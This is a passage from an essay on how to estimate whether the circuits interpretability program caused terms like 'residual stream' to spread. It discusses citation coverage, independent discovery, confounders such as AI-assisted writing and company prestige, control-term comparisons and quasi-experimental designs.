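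To estimate how many citations the database misses, the analyst could take 200 papers whose PDFs definitely cite the 2021 paper and check how many of these citations it contains. If it has 150, its coverage is about 75 per cent, and the corrected number of citing papers is 525 / 0.75, or 700. With a sample of 200, the coverage could plausibly be anywhere from 69 to 81 per cent, so the database could be missing about 120 to 240 citations. A better solution is to search the reference lists for the paper's title, which appears in all these references even when the page number is wrong or the web address is missing.

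## Whether the words would have spread anyway

An analyst who found every use of "residual stream" without error would still know only what happened. Counterfactual influence also depends on what would have happened without the circuits program:

influence = U − U₀

U is the share of transformer papers that use the term, and U₀ is the share that would have used it if the program had never existed. Counting papers gives U, but nobody can observe U₀. A citation shows that an author knew of a work, but not what the author would have written without it. The survey respondents who said that progress would have been slower without interpretability research were guessing at a similar quantity for a whole field.

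U₀ also depends on which outcomes the analyst counts as the same. Without the program, researchers might have kept the name "hidden state" and still learned to think of it as a channel with limited capacity. In that case, the program would have greatly influenced the term they use but hardly affected how they think about it.

### Whether someone else would have had the ideas

Clancy's *How common is independent discovery?* reviews attempts to measure how often separate teams have the same idea. In a 1966 survey of 1,947 academics, 1.2 per cent said that somebody had beaten them to the result they were working on. If they were halfway through their projects on average, the risk over a whole project was about 2.5 per cent. In structural biology, more than one team independently worked on 2.9 per cent of proteins. Another study found that, of 3,488 technical terms that entered evolutionary medicine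 and appeared again in a later year, 5.6 per cent appeared in more than one paper in their first year. That figure probably overstates independent discovery, because the same author may have written several of those papers.

Clancy settles on 2 to 3 per cent as the yearly chance that someone else publishes the idea. At that rate, the chance of a replacement within five years is 10 to 14 per cent. Clancy also considers a yearly rate of 10 per cent for ideas that look important in advance, which would raise the five-year chance to about 41 per cent. Working out how transformers process information was an obvious goal by 2021, so the higher rate seems to suit the circuits program's main ideas better. Both calculations assume that the yearly chance stays constant, which may be wrong.

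Some of the vocabulary was already in print by 2016, so the question for those terms is whether anyone else would have made them popular. "Residual stream" did not become a standard term before the 2021 transformer paper, which suggests that it would not have spread unless someone promoted it. But this evidence is weak, because the 2016 papers that used the term were about image networks, and transformers did not exist until 2017.

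Periods when research groups were isolated from each other offer another clue. Clancy describes how the First World War split scientists into two groups. The share of citations to the other side's work fell by 85 per cent, and the two sides' paper titles grew less alike each year until the war ended. Interpretability had a much milder split, since circuits researchers and the older language-processing community had little contact until mid-2023. An analyst could search the older group's papers from 2022 and early 2023 for descriptions of layers that communicate through a shared vector. If that group developed the idea separately, the idea would probably have spread without the circuits program. The two groups were never fully isolated, though, so the analyst would have to check each case for contact.

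### Other causes of growth

The most obvious alternative cause is the growth of transformer research. Khanbayov and Kurban (2026), in *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research*, labelled the topics of 80,814 main-track papers from five large AI conferences (ACL, CVPR, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS). Fewer than 340 papers a year had a keyword containing "language model" up to 2022, compared with 3,720 in 2025. A term's raw count could therefore have risen about elevenfold even if the share of these papers using it stayed the same.

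Dividing by the number of transformer papers removes this upward bias but can leave a smaller one in either direction. Newcomers tend to learn whatever terms are current, which raises the share of papers that use any recent word. However, many newcomers apply language models to practical tasks and never discuss how the models work internally, which lowers the share for all words about model internals.

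Several of the Distill researchers worked at Anthropic and OpenAI, and the prominence of those companies probably inflates the result as a measure of how useful the ideas were. *Made in academia* (Bikard, 2018) tested the effect of a paper's origin using 39 sets of nearly identical discoveries, each made by at least one university team and one industry team. Across 479 patents, inventors were 23 per cent less likely to cite the university paper than its industry twin. A second study of simultaneous discoveries, Bikard and Marx's *The Location of Academic Institutions and Knowledge Flow to Industry*, found that corporate inventors tend to overlook academic work from outside the main centres of industrial research in their field.

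Both studies concern patents, and machine learning researchers may behave differently. But if they also pay more attention to work from companies, the 2021 transformer paper would have had fewer readers had a university group published it. Whether to subtract this effect depends on the question, because it is part of the program's actual influence but not evidence for the program's ideas. Without the program, Anthropic would still have become prominent and might have popularised a different vocabulary.

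Interpretability researchers who move to other topics also bias the result upwards, because they take their vocabulary with them. A former circuits researcher who designs a new attention layer will probably call the running vector the residual stream. The resulting paper counts as a non-interpretability paper, but the term has not reached anyone new except perhaps the co-authors. The analyst can count papers separately if at least one author has published on interpretability. If 9 per cent of transformer papers used the term and a third of those had such an author, the remaining papers would make up 6 per cent of all transformer papers. This is a cautious estimate, because some co-authors will have learned the idea from their colleague and changed how they work.

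The last of these causes is the growth of interpretability itself. Khanbayov and Kurban counted 13 papers on mechanistic interpretability in 2023, 27 in 2024 and 100 in 2025. From 2024 to 2025, the count rose 3.7-fold while the total number of papers at the five conferences rose from 14,399 to 19,800, so the topic's share grew about 2.7-fold, from 0.19 to 0.51 per cent.

These counts exclude workshops, EMNLP and everything on Anthropic's website, and the topic appeared at three of the five conferences, which the study does not name. Khanbayov and Kurban took their labels from titles and authors' keywords, so some of the increase could come from researchers applying a fashionable label to work they were already doing. Other topics grew about as fast, including flow matching, a way of generating images and other data (3.9-fold), state-space models (3.8-fold) and scaling laws (3.3-fold). The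 rise was therefore not unique, but these topics all come from a list of fast-growing ones, so the comparison can't establish whether it was typical.

Growth in interpretability can create a false rise in outsiders' use of circuits terms, even if the analyst's filter works equally well every year. A filter that missed one in ten interpretability papers would have let through about three of the 27 in 2024 and ten of the 100 in 2025, and most of those papers would use circuits terms.

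As interpretability grows, outsiders have more chances to meet its researchers as co-authors, reviewers and speakers. Khanbayov and Kurban attribute the demand for this research to the spread of large language models, which people increasingly need to understand. If they are right, interpretability would have grown without the circuits program, and outsiders would have picked up some of its vocabulary, though perhaps not the same words. Crediting the program with all of the vocabulary's spread would therefore overstate its influence.

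### Text written with language models

Language models could spread a term without changing what any researcher thinks. An author who writes "hidden state" in a draft might ask a chatbot to improve the wording and get back "residual stream". If the chatbot learned the phrase from circuits papers, as it may have, circuits research would be an indirect cause of the change, but the author might have learned nothing from it.

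The best evidence on how models change scientific vocabulary comes from biomedicine. Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues (2025), in *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary*, searched 15.1 million abstracts from 2010 to 2024. They estimated each word's expected frequency in 2024, q, by extending the trend from 2021 to 2022, and compared it with the actual frequency, p:

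gap = p − q

ratio = p / q

Kobak and colleagues used the ratio of observed to expected frequency to find rare words with unusual growth, and the gap between the two to find common ones. "Delves" was 28 times as frequent as expected. "Potential" appeared in 5.2 percentage points more abstracts than expected, which suggests that at least that share were written or edited with a language model. By combining several such words, they estimated that authors had used a model on at least 13.5 per cent of abstracts in 2024.

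Almost all the excess words in 2024 were style words, such as "crucial" and "showcasing", whereas most of those in 2021 were content words, such as "pandemic". "Residual stream" is a content term, so these results don't show that models make authors more likely to use it. They don't rule it out either, because the data cover only biomedical abstracts, and a rise in a technical term's use caused by models would look much like one caused by growing interest in its subject.

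People can also pick up words from a model. Yakura and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical evidence of Large Language Model's influence on human spoken communication*, found that "delve" became more frequent in podcasts and in 360,445 academic talks on YouTube after ChatGPT's release. *An LLM-Associated Register Shift in Korean Journal Abstracts* (2026) points out that excess words in abstracts come both from text a model drafted or edited and from people whose own vocabulary has changed. Kobak and colleagues could not separate the two, but they expect the second effect to be much smaller and slower.

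An experiment could measure how much language models directly affect the use of circuits terms. *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?* (2024) offers a suitable design. ChatGPT summarised 10,000 human abstracts and wrote new ones from the summaries, and comparing the two sets showed which words it overused. For circuits terms, an analyst could ask current models to edit passages about transformers that say "hidden state", and count how often they change it to "residual stream". Hypothetically, if authors had a model edit 40 per cent of papers, and it introduced the term in 5 per cent of those, it would add two percentage points to the share of papers using the term. Models might also replace "residual stream" with the older name, which would make the count too low. No published study seems to have run this test.

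ChatGPT came out in November 2022, 11 months after the 2021 transformer paper, so chatbots can hardly explain any growth in the words' use during that interval. But few outsiders would have had time to read the paper and publish their own work by then.

There is more direct evidence that models distort citations. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) tested ten models and found that the real works they cited had median citation counts of 359 to 1,132, compared with 50 to 100 in the relevant fields. *Citing Less Critically*, by Liu and colleagues, also found that models preferred famous work, and it measured how closely citing and cited authors were connected through co-authorship. The cited work was by the citing author or a direct collaborator in 7 to 10 per cent of human citations but only 0.5 to 1.6 per cent of model citations, although the team could trace connections for only about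 a quarter of the human citations. If authors let models choose references, a work could therefore appear to have reached people unconnected to its authors even if nobody new had read it.

It is hard to predict how this would affect the 2021 transformer paper. Being well known should help it, but it appeared on a company's website, and *Who Gets Cited?* (2025) describes earlier experiments in which models also preferred prestigious venues. The models in those experiments preferred recent papers, whereas Liu and colleagues found a preference for older ones.

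Models also concentrate on the same works when they can't see which are famous. In *When AI Writes, Who Gets Cited?*, Alemohammad, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave 11 models random sets of 30 real papers with invented authors, altered dates and no citation counts, and let them cite at most ten. The most popular tenth of the papers received 23 to 30 per cent of the citations, compared with 15.6 per cent expected by chance. Eight human experts, who completed 53 of the 120 tasks, showed no such concentration as a group. The papers all concerned one topic, knowledge distillation (training a small model to imitate a larger one), and one expert did most of the human work. The experiment didn't measure what authors eventually publish.

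AI systems that propose research could recycle vocabulary too. In *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration*, Tang and Yang (2026) used such systems to generate 219,655 research ideas and found that the ideas stayed closer to the systems' starting papers than later human work did. A system that started from papers about the residual stream might well keep using the phrase, but Tang and Yang did not examine individual terms.

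### Comparing circuits terms with control terms

An analyst can estimate U₀ using terms from elsewhere in machine learning, because many of the same causes affect them. The numbers in this example are invented.

| Term | Share of transformer papers, first year | Share, later year | Growth factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| "residual stream" | 1% | 9% | 9 |
| Comparable jargon from elsewhere | 2% | 6% | 3 |

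If "residual stream" had grown like the control terms, its share would have risen from 1 to 3 per cent. It rose to 9 per cent, so the excess factor is 9 / 3 = 3. The other 6 points are unexplained growth that might be due to the circuits program.

This calculation assumes that both terms would have grown by the same factor without the program. If they would instead have gained the same number of percentage points, "residual stream" would have reached 5 per cent without the program, and the excess would be only 4 points, or a factor of 1.8. The analyst should choose between these assumptions before seeing the results. Small counts add more uncertainty. With 1,000 papers in each year, 1 per cent is only ten papers, and the excess factor of 3 could plausibly be anywhere from about 1.3 to 7.

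The control terms need to be about as technical and as new as "residual stream", and they should name things that authors could describe in other ways. "Rotary embedding", a 2021 method for encoding token positions in a transformer, would be a poor choice because authors who use the method have to name it. "Hidden state" would be worse because, if authors replaced it with "residual stream", its decline would be part of the effect being measured, and the excess factor would be too large. If the circuits program had made people more interested in the inside of models generally, it might also have increased the use of the control terms, and the factor would be too small.

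An analyst would normally test the assumption by checking whether the terms grew similarly in earlier years. Yakura and colleagues used a more flexible version called a synthetic control, a weighted mixture of other series chosen to follow the word of interest before the event. Any gap between the word and the mixture after the event is an estimate of the event's effect. This would work poorly for "residual stream", because transformer papers from before December 2021 probably contain so few uses that almost any rare term would match its history.

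A better test would use older terms. The analyst could pair terms that entered machine learning around 2017 and were about equally common in their first year, then compare their growth over the next few years. If one term in a pair often grew three times as much as the other without a comparable research program behind it, an excess factor of 3 would be weak evidence that circuits research spread its vocabulary.

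The analyst should also calculate the excess factor for many other terms from the same years as "residual stream", treating each in turn as the term of interest. If 15 out of 100 reached a factor of 3, the same factor for "residual stream" would not be remarkable. In Yakura and colleagues' version of this test on academic talks, the result for "delve" had a p-value of 0.010, so a gap that large was rare among the comparison words.

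Large increases are fairly common in AI. In Khanbayov and Kurban's data, 30 of the 223 topics with at least ten papers in 2022 had at least tripled by 2025. An excess factor of 3 is harder to reach, since the total number of papers more than doubled over the same period. But an analyst who chooses a term after seeing which ones became popular can easily find at least one that reaches it.

Even a well-tested excess factor would combine the effects of everything peculiar to the phrase, including Anthropic's prominence and any preference language models have for it. It would also measure only the spread of the words, not the spread of the ideas.

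### Designs that come closer to a causal answer

Simultaneous discoveries would help with the problem of prominence. Bikard compares them to human twins, who share their genes and so help researchers study the effects of environment. If a university group and the circuits group published nearly the same idea at about the same time, comparing the later success of the two versions would show how much the source mattered.

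*Idea twins* (Bikard, 2020) describes a way to find such pairs automatically, by looking for papers that later authors often cite together in the same brackets, which suggests that they credit both with the same idea. The method found 10,927 pairs in PubMed, a database of biomedical research. In interpretability, it would produce many false twins, because authors often cite several well-known works together just to introduce the field. Someone would have to check that the papers shared an idea and appeared within a few months of each other. Yun and colleagues' work on "transformer factors" is a possible twin for *Toy Models of Superposition*, but it came out the year before and approached the subject differently.

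Two papers that reached the same idea independently would show that it did not depend on one group. But comparing them can't show how researchers would have thought if neither had appeared. The lack of a second paper would not prove that an idea was irreplaceable either, because other groups may have dropped similar projects once the circuits papers came out.

Another approach is to follow the same authors before and after they encounter circuits research, for example through a talk, a course or a first paper with an interpretability researcher. Their earlier papers show whether they already wrote "residual stream" or described layers as reading and writing. The main difficulty is that people choose what to attend, so those who go to a talk on circuits may have been about to adopt the vocabulary anyway.

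In *Intentional and serendipitous diffusion of ideas*, Teplitskiy, Park and colleagues (2022) used timetable clashes at 25 computer science conferences to address this problem. An app recorded which papers people liked, and those who liked two talks at the same time could not attend both. A University of Michigan School of Information news item reports that attending a talk made researchers more likely to cite the work. A similar study of circuits research could measure vocabulary instead of citations. In another invented example, if 15 per cent of people who were free to attend a talk later used its terms, compared with 9 per cent of equally interested people who had a clash, the talk would have increased use of the terms by about 6 percentage points. The idea's full effect could be larger, because people who missed the talk could still read the paper.

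Accidents can create similar comparisons. *Serendipity in Science* (2023) examined a change in cataloguing rules that moved journals to different library shelves. Scientists became 1.4 to 7.2 per cent more likely to cite unfamiliar journals that had ended up near ones they knew. Circuits research spread mainly online, where the equivalent might be a sudden change in which papers a recommendation system showed.

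Random assignment would provide stronger evidence still. For *Science Is Shaped by Wikipedia* (2017), Thompson and Hanley wrote new Wikipedia articles on chemistry and published a random selection of them. Ideas from the published articles had more effect on later journal papers than ideas from the unpublished ones, which shows that a clear summary can spread ideas that other people discovered. Researchers could do the same with new interpretability concepts by publishing explanations of a random half and tracking the use of terms from both halves. It is too late to run this experiment on "residual stream", since most of the people it would need to reach may already know the term.

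These exposure studies all compare people in a world where the circuits program exists. They can show that contact with its ideas changes what some researchers write, but not which ideas those researchers would have met if the program had not existed.

Dated drafts and code can at least establish the order of events. In structural biology, teams usually deposit a protein model in a confidential database before publication, and Clancy explains that these records show when two groups were working independently on the same protein. Machine learning has no such archive, but preprints often have several dated versions, and code repositories record each change. If the code for a wider stream was finished months before "residual stream" appeared in any draft or comment, the team probably added the phrase later as a label. If every "hidden state" became "residual stream" during one round of language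 editing, that would suggest a chatbot or a copy-editor made the change.

These records are often private or incomplete, and an engineer may have had the circuits picture in mind from the start without mentioning it in a comment. The order of events is also more useful for ruling out a source than for confirming one. If "residual stream" first appeared in a team's draft in February 2022, the team could have learned it from the 2021 transformer paper, found it in one of the 2016 papers or come up with it themselves.
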